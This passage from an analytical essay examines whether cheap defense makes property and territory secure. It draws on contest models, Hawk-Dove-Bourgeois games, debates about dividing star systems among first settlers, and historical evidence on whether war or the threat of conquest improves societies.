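Doubling your spending doubles your odds of winning at *m* = 1 and multiplies them by eight at *m* = 3. Suppose an attacker, perhaps an alliance, spends ten times as much as an owner with a defensive advantage of θ = 99. The attacker wins about 9 percent of the time at *m* = 1 but 91 percent of the time at *m* = 3. So a forecast that defense will be cheap also needs to estimate how easily a big enough attacker could overwhelm it.

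In Hirshleifer's model, the order breaks down when *m* rises above about one. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) found that this result depends on treating each group as a single actor. In a real group, every member would like the others to do the fighting. Once Hausken included this free-riding, groups went on both fighting and producing at higher values of *m*, although a high *m* still made the balance easier to upset. Cheap defense should also help in Hirshleifer's model, since an owner who spends 1 on guards is further from ruin than one who spends 25. The result is many independent owners, both free and despotic, instead of one empire.

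Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, distinguished offensive weapons from fortifications, which don't threaten anyone. They asked when neither side would build offensive weapons, leaving every claim fully secure. They also found no simple relationship between security and welfare. In the contest above, for example, inexpensive partial security can leave an owner better off than expensive complete security. An owner at θ = 2 can buy complete security for 50, which leaves 50, while the owner in the table at θ = 9 loses the land one time in ten and still nets 81.

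Unequal starting wealth can delay deterrence. *Predation and Accumulation* (Grossman and Kim 1995), a companion model, follows a dynasty of potential predators and a dynasty of prey over several generations. When the predators start out much poorer, the prey tolerate them instead of paying to deter them. The predators then grow richer relative to the prey, and the prey's property becomes less secure with each generation, until one generation builds enough fortifications to stop the raids. The fortifications are costly, so that generation accumulates productive capital more slowly than its parents did, and the predators keep what they have already taken.

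Poverty can also make attack attractive. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, modeled an attacker and a defender who each divide a fixed endowment between weapons and consumption. If the attacker wins, it also takes the defender's goods. When the attacker starts with 10 and the defender with 100, with equal costs and no defensive advantage, the attacker does best to put everything into weapons. The defender spends about 23 on protection, more than twice the attacker's whole endowment, and still loses 30 percent of the time. The attacker ends up with about 23 on average, compared with 10 if it had consumed its endowment peacefully.

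A defender who armed first could deter this attacker only by spending half its endowment. If we add a defensive advantage of θ = 99 to the model, spending 1 is enough. The poor attacker then keeps its 10 and the rich defender keeps 99. The defensive advantage ends the violence and also removes one way for the poor to gain on the rich, regardless of how the defender got its 100.

### Hawk, Dove and Bourgeois

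Owners may keep their property even where defense has no advantage. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied this possibility with a game about animals that compete for a resource, such as a territory. A Hawk always fights. A Dove gives way to a Hawk and shares with another Dove. Suppose the resource is worth *V* = 4 and losing a fight causes an injury that lowers the loser's payoff by *C* = 10. Two Hawks each win half their fights, so each averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 4 and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves get 2 each.

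If nobody considers ownership, the population settles at 40 percent Hawks and 60 percent Doves, where both average a payoff of 1.2 per encounter.

In Maynard Smith (1982), in *Asymmetric games*, each contest is between an owner and an intruder who both know which of them is which. Ownership changes neither the value of the resource nor the odds in a fight. He added a strategy with the name Bourgeois: fight if you are the owner, yield if you are the intruder. If each animal is the owner half the time, the average payoffs to the strategy on the left are these:

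| | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Bourgeois** | −1.5 | 3 | 2 |

The last column shows why the rule resists invasion. In a population of Bourgeois animals, each averages 2, because the owner takes 4 and the intruder retreats with nothing. A rare Hawk also takes 4 when it is the owner, but when it intrudes, the owner fights back, which lowers the Hawk's average to 0.5. A rare Dove shares when it owns and retreats when it doesn't, for an average of 1. Since neither can spread, biologists call the Bourgeois strategy evolutionarily stable.

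The convention raises the average payoff from 1.2 to 2 by eliminating injuries, but it rewards possession regardless of merit. An intruder yields to an owner that drove out the last occupant an hour ago just as it would to one that had raised ten broods there. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, compared the use of cues such as ownership to tossing a coin. Size can also serve as a cue. Funnel-web spiders judge each other's weight by vibrating the web, and a researcher can turn a likely loser into a winner by gluing a bit of lead to its back.

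The payoffs are the same if the rule is reversed, so that every owner yields and every intruder fights. Nobody gets hurt, everyone averages 2, and a rare Hawk averages 0.5. Like Bourgeois, this "paradoxical" convention is stable if an injury takes away more than the resource is worth. The lecture notes for the University of Helsinki's *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011) give Maynard Smith's example of a social spider, *Oecobius civitas*. A spider driven out of its retreat may dart into another's, and the occupant then leaves to look for a new one. But the reverse rule is almost nonexistent in nature, as *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* notes, and the simple game can't explain why.

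A defensive advantage offers one explanation. If the owner wins a fraction *q* of fights, an owner who fights an attacking intruder can expect 4*q* − 10(1 − *q*), while yielding brings 0. Fighting is better once *q* exceeds 10/14, or about 71 percent. For example, an owner who wins nine fights in ten averages 2.6 by fighting, and an intruder who insists on fighting averages −8.6. When the defensive advantage is large enough, owners have no reason to give way, so the reverse convention cannot last and the choice of convention is no longer arbitrary but favors whoever is already there.

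The stability of Bourgeois also depends on everyone taking a turn as owner. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, considered what happens when some animals don't. When territories last a long time, vacant ones are rare, and an animal can't breed without one, an animal that has no territory gains nothing by respecting ownership. It will probably die without offspring anyway, so it has almost nothing to lose even in a fight that is likely to kill it. In the game's terms, *C* shrinks toward zero, while *V* rises because a winner whom others respect will keep the territory for years. Grafen called this the "desperado effect." He concluded that animals fight in earnest over long-term territories, and that owners who keep theirs do so because they are the better fighters. He distinguished respect for ownership, which is a convention, from respect for particular owners,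 which reflects their strength.

Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) replied in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* with a model in which the gains and losses from fighting depend on how the animals behave. For instance, owners die, so an animal without a territory may do better to wait for a vacancy than to risk its life. When every animal fought at the start, the most likely result was partial or complete respect for owners. But universal fighting could persist if animals without territories died young and seldom found a vacancy.

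The desperado effect qualifies the conclusion that raiding dies out. The raider in the contest model stops because his resources are worth more in another use. A landless person who has no other use for them may attack at θ = 99, even though such attacks fail 99 times in 100. The owner then needs guards every year, whereas a wall would be enough if nobody attacked. Cheap defense stops raiding most reliably where people without property can find wages, vacant land or a chance to leave, because they then have something to lose.

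### What the models leave out

In the model, the contest happens once, over land of fixed value, but real holdings grow, and growth attracts raiders. If the land doubles in value after an owner has spent 11.11 at θ = 9 to deter every raid, and the defenses stay the same, a raider will spend about 41 and win 29 percent of the time. Dal Bó, Hernández and Mazzuca (2015) examined this problem for early states in *The Paradox of Civilization*, using Sumer and Egypt as illustrations. They found that prosperity makes conflict worse where a society cannot improve its defenses, but may pay for its own protection where it can. Growth also matters between owners who are both perfectly safe, because one may become much richer than the other without any fighting.

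Technology also changes, and θ changes with it. If a new weapon cuts the defensive advantage from 99 to 9, an owner who has spent only 1.01 faces a raider who will spend 21 and win about 70 percent of the time. Owners used to spending little on defense may be the least prepared for this. An expected increase in the defensive advantage is also dangerous, because a raider who thinks walls will become unbeatable next year has a reason to attack now. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a general form of this incentive, in which a side that cares a lot about the future may choose war over a settlement because victory improves its position for years.

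Raiders can form coalitions to pool their budgets, and owners can do the same to share defenses. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that forming groups tends to reduce the total effort spent on fighting, even counting members' disputes over how to divide the winnings. But they also find that hierarchical government reduces conflict among the ruled while creating better-organized fights between autocratic rulers. Cheap border defense could reduce those fights too, while leaving each autocrat in power.

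The model's largest omission is what happens inside the holding. It has one owner, who pays for the defense and enjoys the land. In a country, subjects may pay for the walls while the ruler enjoys what they protect, so even expensive defense may cost him little. The soldiers who man the walls can also be used against the subjects. If the ruler takes 100 from the land and his subjects bear the full cost of deterrence, he nets 100 whether θ is 2 or 99, while the subjects pay 50 at θ = 2 and 1.01 at θ = 99. The subjects therefore have good reason to want defense to be cheap, even under a ruler they would like to be rid of.

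## Who owns what when conquest stops

The contest models assume that the land already has an owner. They show the resources he must use to keep it, and under Maynard Smith's Bourgeois rule, intruders give way to him however he acquired it. Once attack is no longer worthwhile, much depends on who owns the land at that time.

Writers on the long-run future raise this problem about star systems, which the first settlers might be able to hold for as long as they like. This could be reason for both worry and hope. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill worries that a bad early division might never be undone. A reader who replied to Carlsmith's talk is hopeful because ruthless latecomers could not take what gentler societies had already settled.

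### A division that could last

Castles and trenches favored defenders until new weapons overcame them. MacAskill thinks defense dominance could last if defenders still have the advantage at "technological maturity," the hypothetical point at which society has discovered essentially everything it could discover. No later invention could then remove that advantage, and even a weak holder could keep its territory against stronger rivals.

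He argues that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds them at the start could hold them indefinitely. He also thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after machines start to speed up research and industry. By his estimate, minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

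That is a great deal of energy for people, though little for the Sun, which gives off as much in one minute as humanity would use in nearly forty million years at its present rate. Only a group that already owned an enormous industry in space could launch on that scale, so very few may be able to take part.

### Finders, bidders and planners

MacAskill considers three ways to divide the stars. Under "finders keepers," the groups with the most power in the early years of settlement get nearly everything. An auction favors whoever is richest at the time. A principled procedure could favor anyone, depending on the principle, and he warns that a misguided one would also have bad results.

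An invented example shows how much these rules differ. Society A has 1 million people and half of all wealth, and it can launch probes first. Society B has 10 million people and 40 percent of the wealth, and can launch a year later. Society C has 89 million people and 10 percent of the wealth, and cannot launch. Each society bids all its wealth in the auction, and all probes travel at the same speed.

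| Rule | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finders keepers** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Auction** | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| **Equal share per person** | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| **Equal share per society** | 33% | 33% | 33% |

B gets nothing under finders keepers because its probes reach every star a year after A's. If C had to keep back half its money to feed its people, its share in the auction would drop from the figure in the table to about 5 percent.

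None of these figures depends on how the societies treat their members, so a rule that looks fair between societies may be very unfair to the people in them. If C is a tyranny, for example, the equal share per person gives its ruler 89 percent of the stars, unless the shares go to the people themselves and they can keep them.

Finders keepers also penalizes societies that deliberate before expanding. One comment on Carlsmith's talk lists a race to launch probes as one way less reflective or less cautious agents could gain an advantage. The size of the penalty depends on how fast the probes travel. Suppose one society launches immediately at 98 percent of the speed of light, and another deliberates for a century, then launches at 99 percent. The careful society loses every star within about 9,700 light-years but reaches more distant ones first. If its probes were no faster than its rival's,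 it would lose them all.

The United States tried versions of all three rules in what is now Oklahoma. Settlers raced for plots in 1889, and some sneaked in early and hid until the start. The government used a lottery for another tract in 1901 and sold a third by sealed bids in 1906. The rules rewarded speed, luck and money respectively, but the government could apply them only because it already controlled the land, which Native American nations had lost under pressure.

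### Why trade may not even things out

Owners of star systems might later sell them or give them away. MacAskill accepts this but thinks the starting allocation would still strongly influence the final one.

A dynasty that sells territory at a fair price stays about as rich as it was. If it owns 80 of 100 star systems and sells 30, it has 50 systems plus the price of 30. Buyers also need something to offer. Carlsmith points out that markets satisfy people's preferences in proportion to how much money they have. He expects human labor to become hopelessly uncompetitive once machines can do nearly all of it more efficiently, so people who received no stars might not be able to earn enough to buy any.

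A generous owner may give away half its territory, but a tyrant doesn't have to, so gifts are likely to come from the owners who caused the least concern.

On Earth, secure property has seldom kept people's shares of wealth fixed. Britain's great landowners kept most of their estates through most of the nineteenth century, but their share of wealth fell as industrialists built fortunes on factories and railways rather than farmland. At technological maturity there would be no new industries to discover, and if every star already had an owner, there would be no unclaimed resources either. Shares could still shift if some owners used up their fuel while others saved it, but this is a much smaller opportunity than the industrialists had.

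### Goodness against the locusts

Carlsmith asks whether good values can compete successfully over the long term, and he separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. The first is a wasteful race, in which settlers burn resources to reach the stars before each other, though all would prefer to go slower. They could solve this by making and keeping an agreement. The second problem arises when one party's values give it a competitive advantage that others can't copy. This is harder to solve because that party has no reason to make an agreement.

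The strategy-stealing assumption implies that good values do not put an agent at a disadvantage when it competes with others. Carlsmith takes the term from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and illustrates it with a utilitarian competing against an agent that wants only to make paperclips. Both gather resources, arm themselves and bargain in the same way. They differ only at the end, when one turns its resources into happiness and the other into paperclips.

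Locust-like values break this symmetry. The paperclip maker would join a pact against burning galaxies for a little extra speed, since it wants something left to make paperclips from, but a locust would refuse because it wants to burn them. Carlsmith likewise says that if war in space does not favor defense, peaceful societies would have to match the locusts' arsenals, and no treaty could end the arms race because the locusts enjoy building arms.

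He also lists more ordinary disadvantages. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, may have fragile human bodies to protect, or may put effort into keeping their descendants' values from drifting. Easy defense would help with some of these. A scrupulous society with strong defenses doesn't need to match its rival's treachery in war, and its members' frailty matters less if nobody can reach them. But those defenses may not stop a rival from winning over its members by persuasion.

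Carlsmith concedes that the locust is a slightly unfair example, because he chose it from all possible values for its competitive advantage, and real competition may never produce a locust. He still expects competition to push values in that direction, because an agent that comes to value power for its own sake may gain an edge over one that values power only as a means.

He concludes that the best futures would probably require restricting competition a good deal, at least from locusts. That could mean forbidding anyone to create them, or limiting settlement, reproduction and military power. He finds these measures frightening and compares them to Cronus eating his children so that none could overthrow him. If defense took few enough resources, societies might not need an authority to impose such limits.

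### The 80 percent reply

The commenter who replied to Carlsmith's *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* on LessWrong makes this case with numbers. They start from an 80 percent chance that space favors defense and infer that doing nothing about locusts might lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value. They agree that serious precautions would be necessary if defense turned out not to be dominant, or while people were still unsure.

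The step from 80 to 20 assumes that locusts take everything if defense fails and nothing if it holds. The second half of that is doubtful, because cheap defense would also protect whatever locusts had claimed before the borders hardened. Let *s* be the share they claim early, and *v* the fraction of value lost wherever they rule. The expected loss is then

*v* × (0.2 + 0.8*s*)

With *v* = 1 and *s* = 0, this gives the commenter's 20 percent. The loss rises to 28 percent if locusts claim a tenth of the stars first, and to 60 percent if they claim half. Locusts are by definition the fastest settlers, so there is little reason to expect *s* to be zero unless someone prevents them from arising or they start late.

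The value of *v* is uncertain too. Carlsmith points out that locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and that consciousness might come with such intelligence, in which case a locust world might keep some of what people care about. He also takes seriously the possibility that a locust world would contain a great deal of suffering, which would push *v* above 1.

Secure borders would at least stop the damage from spreading. A locust that has burned its own territory and cannot take anyone else's has nothing left to grow on, so its share of what remains shrinks. A tyrant who patiently saves his fuel would not lose his share this way. The argument that defense dominance favors benign values is therefore stronger against locusts than against ordinary tyrants.

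### How safe is a star?

The first reason a commenter in the same discussion gave was distance. Things in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach reasonably soon, so whoever gets to some resources first can devote a small fraction of them to defense and be fairly safe unless an attacker uses far more.

A major counterargument in the same comment is that the most efficient large structures in space may be easy targets because they can't dodge quickly enough. Defense would then reduce output even if nobody ever attacked, because owners would have to use less efficient structures. The loss would be greatest for people who want to build something large and lasting.

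Destructive chain reactions are the other danger. An attacker might be able to make stars explode or collapse matter into black holes. The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower-energy state and the change spreads outward, destroying everything it reaches. One participant put the chance that anyone could ever trigger this at about 40 percent. Another asked how that was compatible with defense dominance. The answer was that defense dominance means the first arrival can easily defend resources from others *who want them*, and vacuum decay gives nobody any resources.

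That definition is consistent, but it leaves out extortion, which an owner would care about. A small group that could destroy everything might demand territory in exchange for not doing so. The initial allocation would then be insecure even though conquest was impossible.

Beren Millidge (2025) discusses the physics at greater length in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, though he stresses that he is not a physicist. He imagines a war between two civilizations, one controlling all the energy of the Milky Way and the other all the energy of Andromeda, about 2.5 million light-years away. He rules out faster-than-light travel and assumes that both sides are equally capable and well prepared.

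The attacker's most powerful weapon is a laser powered by the stars of an entire galaxy. By Millidge's figures, it could blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, and its light would arrive without warning. But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam can hit stars and anything fixed around them, but it will almost certainly miss a habitat that changes course at random.

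Projectiles moving at close to the speed of light can correct their aim on the way, but they are still slower than light. If they travelled at 90 percent of its speed, a defender who saw the launch would have more than a quarter of a million years to prepare. A small push makes a projectile miss, so the defender doesn't have to destroy it. Invasion ships would have to brake, which could take thousands of years and would be visible across the galaxy.

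Millidge concludes that defenders have a fairly strong advantage in wars between galaxies, but only if they give up their fixed structures or treat them as expendable, and scatter their people and machines among billions of moving habitats. He thus accepts the soft-target objection and argues for giving up some efficiency in exchange for safety. A young or careless civilization that had not taken these steps could lose nearly everything in a first strike.

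Millidge finds only a small defensive advantage between neighboring solar systems, where an attacker's targeting information is years old, rather than millions of years old as it is between galaxies. This weakens MacAskill's version of the worry, which is about star systems, and equally weakens the hope that a peaceful system could live safely beside a locust one. If Millidge is right, the territory that can be held securely is more like a galaxy. He expects short wars early in a galaxy's settlement, wherever rival colonizers arrive at about the same time, followed by a nearly permanent winner. Many owners would therefore have won their galaxies by conquest before it stopped.

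### Who the first holders are

The number of first holders affects the risk that tyrants hold everything more than it affects the average share they hold. Suppose each holder has a 30 percent chance of being a tyrant. With one holder, the whole domain has a 30 percent chance of being a tyranny. With ten equal and independent holders, tyrants still hold 30 percent on average, but the chance that they hold everything falls to about 6 in a million. The chance of no tyranny anywhere also falls, from 70 percent to about 3 percent. Ten holders are better for someone who mainly fears a world without any free society, but worse for someone who thinks even one permanent tyranny would be intolerable.

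The calculation fails if the same process picks all ten holders, so it matters how they gained control. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become dictators of the world are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. An early war for a galaxy might select for similar traits, and a race to claim stars would select for haste. Ten winners of such contests would resemble one another far more than ten societies drawn at random.

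Whether the holders' values can still change also matters. MacAskill cares more about this than about whether a particular person or regime survives, and he counts a plan for revising one's values as part of those values. A holder committed to open debate could own a galaxy forever and still come to treat its members better. Even a dictator could reflect or give up power, but MacAskill thinks this is less likely because a dictator never has to answer an opponent's arguments. Rulers who do not die and institutions run by AI could slow such change further.

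A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of the essay, wondered whether several lasting institutions with conflicting values might fight, with natural selection determining which survived. Strong defenses would prevent that kind of selection.

A ruler who lacks permanent security when conquest stops can still gain it in stages. MacAskill describes a government that can make itself very likely to stay in power for 10 years, uses those years to secure the next 20, and uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity." A group might also extend what it controls, at first securing only its own position and later making particular laws permanent.

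Longer terms alone are not enough. If a government has a 90 percent chance of surviving each term, its chance of completing ten terms, or 10,230 years, is only about 35 percent, and it falls with each further term. If the risk of failure instead shrinks tenfold each term, from 10 percent to 1 percent to 0.1 percent and so on, the chance of lasting forever is about 89 percent. Escape velocity therefore requires the risk per term to shrink fast enough as terms accumulate. Strong defenses remove the risk of foreign conquest from every term, leaving mostly the risk from the ruler's own subjects, officials and heirs.

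The same process can preserve decent institutions. MacAskill suggests the founders of the United States may turn out to be an example. They wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted, in modified form, for more than two centuries, and those values could shape the distant future if the country leads when lasting institutions become possible. But the constitution also protected slavery, which took amendments and a civil war to end, and the founders would have made that protection permanent if they had been able to fix their values forever in 1787.

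## Would conquest or the threat of it do better?

A bad starting division counts against strong defenses only if an alternative would have improved on it. The usual alternative is war. When conquest is possible, a tyranny and a freer neighbor can each take the other's land, and both suffer losses in the fighting.

### When fighting beats freezing

Suppose a decent society holds a share *s* = 0.4 of the world and a tyranny holds the rest. A world entirely under the decent society would be worth 1, and a world entirely under the tyranny would be worth 0. If strong defenses freeze the borders, the world is worth 0.4. If the two sides fight to the finish instead, the war destroys a fraction *c* = 0.2 of everything and the winner takes what is left. With *p* as the decent side's chance of winning, war is worth 0.8*p* on average, so it beats the freeze only if

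*p* > *s*/(1 − *c*) = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5

If war destroyed nothing, the threshold probability of victory would be 0.4, the decent side's share. Open conflict therefore does better only if decent societies win more often than their size would suggest, and by enough to make up for the damage. If war destroyed 60 percent of everything, even certain victory would only break even.

The threshold also depends on how bad the tyranny is. If a world under it would be worth *v*, war beats the freeze when

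*p* > [(*s* + (1 − *s*)*v*)/(1 − *c*) − *v*] / (1 − *v*)

The threshold falls to 0.375 at *v* = −1, where life under the tyranny is as bad as life in the decent society is good. It rises to 0.75 for a mild tyranny with *v* = 0.5.

The figure of 0.375 comes from a formula that treats war as shrinking the world, so if the tyrant wins, the destruction counts as a benefit because it leaves him less to rule. Subtracting 0.2 for the dead instead, whoever wins, gives a threshold of 0.5 at *v* = −1 and 0.6 at *v* = 0.

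Open conflict also rarely means a single war. If a second war destroys another fifth of what remains before any rebuilding, the decent side needs a 62.5 percent chance of winning in the end. After five such wars, less than 0.4 of the world would be left, so even a certain final victory would be worse than the freeze.

The tyranny might also reform without a war. A one-in-four chance of reform raises the original threshold from 0.5 to about 0.58. If a tyranny that conquered everyone would never reform, because it had no freer neighbor to learn from, the threshold would be about 0.69.

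### War and the growth of states

The best evidence that war favors something worth having concerns the growth of large states. In *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies*, Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2013) asked how people came to live in societies of millions. They proposed that war weeds out societies without "ultrasocial" norms and institutions, such as trust in people outside one's own ethnic group, professional bureaucracies and formal education. These norms and institutions benefit the whole society but burden particular people and provinces, so they tend to lapse without outside pressure.

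The team built a simulation on a map of Africa, Europe and Asia divided into squares 100 kilometers across. Each farming square began as an independent community. A state's power grew with its size and with the average number of ultrasocial traits among its communities. An attack succeeded with probability (*A* − *D*)/(*A* + *D*), where *A* was the attacker's power and *D* the defender's, and always failed when *D* was larger. An attacker with a power of 9 would beat a defender with a power of 3 half the time. If mountains raised the defender's power to 6, the attacker's chance would fall to one in five.

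After a successful attack, the losing community joined the winner's state and might also take on its traits. In reality, this change in traits could happen through religious conversion, assimilation, expulsion or killing. The change was more likely if the attackers had advanced weapons, which spread outward from the steppe as chariots and cavalry once did, and less likely in mountains.

The simulation accounted for 65 percent of the variation in where large states stood between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. When the team removed the effect of mountains, the figure fell to 48 percent. When they removed the effect of weapons on whether the losers took on the winners' traits, it fell to 16 percent.

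If defenses were strong enough to stop every attack in this simulation, ultrasocial traits could no longer spread. How common they were would depend only on how often communities gained and lost them on their own. If communities were nine times as likely to lose a trait as to gain it, only a tenth would have it in the long run. That is a bleak forecast for a world without conquest, but Turchin and colleagues assumed that communities lose these traits more readily than they gain them, and did not test it. They also deliberately left out every kind of competition except war.

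*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) compares war with rival explanations for social complexity, using Seshat, a databank of past societies. The team followed 373 societies in 35 regions century by century and tested which of 17 factors predicted later changes in a society's size, its levels of hierarchy and the sophistication of its government. The spread of cavalry and iron was the strongest predictor. Other military technology and farming also mattered, while public works, trade and class divisions added little. By the team's equation, the arrival of both iron and cavalry made a society's scale after a century roughly twice what it would otherwise have been.

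The order of events makes this stronger evidence than a resemblance between two maps, but much of the field relies on the same records. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and comparative history, found eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, and six of them used the Seshat database.

None of the three outcomes measures how well people lived. A longer chain of command counts as greater complexity, and Turchin and colleagues note that the growth of states brought "deeper inequalities and entrenched class hierarchies." A capable bureaucracy can distribute grain in a famine, but it can also deport a conquered people, as Assyria's did. The evidence that war builds large, organized states is fairly good, but it does not show that decent societies win wars more often than their size would suggest.

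### Generous at home, hostile abroad

War might also favor kindness within a group. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulated 20 groups of early humans, each with 26 members of the same generation. Each person was either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them ("parochial"). An altruist gave up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shared, so altruists got back less than a tenth of what they gave up. Tolerant people gained from peaceful dealings with tolerant members of other groups, and parochial people went without those gains.

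Altruism and parochialism were therefore both losing strategies within a group. But people with both traits fought for their group, and groups with more fighters tended to win. The winners' children then replaced the dead on both sides. In the simulation, the two traits could spread only together.

The population spent most of its time near one of two states. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people were parochial altruists, three-quarters of dealings between groups were hostile, and war killed 3.6 percent of the population each generation. In the peaceful state, parochial altruists made up only 4 percent, and most people were tolerant and selfish. Switches between the states were rare, but a switch could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

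If this model is right, conditions that encourage one of the two kinds of benign values discourage the other. War makes people generous to their own group and hostile to others, while peace makes them tolerant and less willing to sacrifice for their neighbors. A world where attackers never gained anything would settle near the peaceful state.

The peaceful state might still be the better place to live. With the simulation's standard values, the average person gains roughly 0.016 from the group and outsiders combined in the peaceful state and 0.009 in the warlike one, not counting war deaths. Trade with outsiders more than makes up for the lost generosity. But Choi and Bowles chose those values, and a lower value for trade could reverse the comparison.

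They also said they had no evidence for the genes in their model, and that teaching and experience can override hostility to outsiders. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025) write in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* that most scholars now find the genetic version implausible. The idea might still describe how people's preferences change within a lifetime or a few generations, so the team looked for such changes in real conflicts.

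One of their studies was among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who regularly fight neighboring peoples. Of the participants living near the border, 54 percent had been involved in violent conflict in the previous six months, compared with 16 percent of those living several days' walk inland. The border group was more generous to an unknown fellow Nyangatom. Nearly everyone favored a fellow Nyangatom over a member of a hostile people to some extent, but the two groups did not differ in how much.

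In another study, 236 Americans divided money in the context of two rivalries, such as Republicans against Democrats or meat-eaters against non-meat-eaters. They favored their own side somewhat more in the rivalry they considered most intense, but they were no more generous to fellow members at their own expense. The model predicts that generosity and hostility rise together, and neither study found this. Both studies compared existing differences in conflict, so neither can firmly show what conflict causes.

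### The threat of conquest

Fear of conquest can change a state that is never conquered. The weapons measure in Seshat partly reflects this fear. Turchin and colleagues used it because people invest in costly armor and defenses when their neighbors threaten them. Preparing for war may therefore have contributed as much to the growth of large states as losing wars did.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson modeled how fear affects rulers in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006). New technology and institutions can make a country richer but also make it easier for rivals to replace its ruler, so the ruler may block these changes. In an invented example, a ruler expects 100 in revenue. Railways would raise this to 110 if he kept power, but they would also create a 20 percent chance that he is overthrown. His expected revenue with railways is therefore only 88, so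 he blocks them.

Now suppose the ruler of a backward country has a 25 percent chance of losing a war to a neighbor, and railways would remove that danger. Blocking them is then worth only 75 to him, so he builds them. Strong natural defenses would put him back in the first situation, in which he keeps his country poor to protect his position.

Part of Acemoglu and Robinson's result favors defense, because they found that rulers are also unlikely to block development when they are very secure at home. If railways raised the risk of overthrow by only 5 percentage points, they would be worth 104.5 to the ruler, and he would build them without any foreign threat. The rulers most likely to block change are safe from foreigners but afraid of their own elites or subjects.

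Nineteenth-century Russia is one of their main cases. Its rulers feared what railways and factories might do to the social order and were slow to allow them. After Britain, France and their allies defeated Russia in the Crimean War, the government freed the serfs in 1861 and promoted railways. Japan changed even faster after American warships arrived in 1853. Within twenty years, without being conquered, it had abolished its feudal lords' domains and begun building a national school system.

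But fear of conquest doesn't always help subjects. In 1931 Stalin told Soviet managers that the country was fifty or a hundred years behind its rivals and had ten years to catch up or be crushed. His government took grain from the peasants to pay for industry, and millions starved. An outside threat pushes a ruler toward whatever strengthens the state, which may be schools or forced labor. Japan's reforms also gave it the means to invade its neighbors.

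Africa's fixed borders offer a test of what happens when the threat of conquest disappears. In *War and the State in Africa* (1990), the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst argued that war forced European rulers to collect taxes efficiently and gave their subjects a reason to identify with the state. Most African states became independent without having to fight for their borders, and in 1964 their governments agreed to respect the colonial ones. A government could therefore keep a distant province without building roads to it or winning its people's loyalty. Herbst contrasted this with South Korea and Taiwan, where constant danger helped governments raise resources.

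Boaz Atzili found in *Good Fences, Bad Neighbors* (2012) that when other states guarantee a weak state's borders, it tends to stay weak, and its internal conflicts then spread to its neighbors. In Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mobutu Sese Seko ruled for more than thirty years while roads and public services decayed. In 1996 Rwanda and Uganda backed a rebellion that overthrew him the following year. A second war began in 1998 and drew in armies from several countries, but the country's borders did not change. Estimates of the deaths, mostly from disease and hunger, run into the millions, though researchers dispute the highest figures.

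These borders were safe because other governments recognized them, not because they were hard to attack. A state that depended on its own defenses would still have to build and man them. Zaire's army could not stop an invasion, so the country is a poor example of a state that was easy to defend. It is a better example of outside recognition helping a ruler stay in office after his state had stopped working.

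The comparison with Europe also leaves out the states that lost. War may have made the survivors capable, but the historian Charles Tilly counted about five hundred more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900.

A threat has to be credible to have any effect, which requires that some attacks succeed. In the example at the start, if fear raises the value of life under the tyranny from 0 to 0.2, the world is worth 0.52 instead of 0.4. One war that destroys a fifth of everything and leaves the borders unchanged lowers that to about 0.42, and a second lowers it to 0.33, so the threat does good only if it is rarely carried out. The calculation also leaves out how the decent society responds to fear, which may include conscription and censorship.

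### What happens after conquest

Conquest can end terrible governments. In 1979, Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia ended the rule of the Khmer Rouge, which had caused the deaths of well over a million people. Vietnam was itself a one-party state, so a conqueror does not have to be free to improve on the government it removes. Tanzania's army overthrew Idi Amin in Uganda the same year, but the government that soon followed also killed a great many civilians.

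The Second World War is the standard example of a war worth winning. It ended Nazi rule and helped turn West Germany and Japan into lasting democracies. It also killed about 3 percent of the world's population, and the Soviet Union, one of the victors, imposed dictatorships across Eastern Europe that lasted more than forty years.

In *Forced to Be Free?*, Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten (2013) studied seventy cases in the twentieth century in which foreign powers replaced a country's government, to see whether West Germany and Japan were typical. Earlier studies had often counted many kinds of intervention together and paid too little attention to where democracies choose to intervene. Downes and Monten found that imposing a new government rarely brought democracy. Sponsoring elections and building institutions helped only in countries that were already fairly rich, were not deeply divided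 by ethnicity, and had some experience of representative government. The countries where outsiders most want to change the regime are usually poor and divided.

This changes the arithmetic, which assumed that everything the decent side wins becomes decent. Suppose instead that each conquered territory has a chance *q* of becoming decent and is otherwise worth 0. Then war beats the freeze only if

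*p* > 0.5/(0.4 + 0.6*q*)

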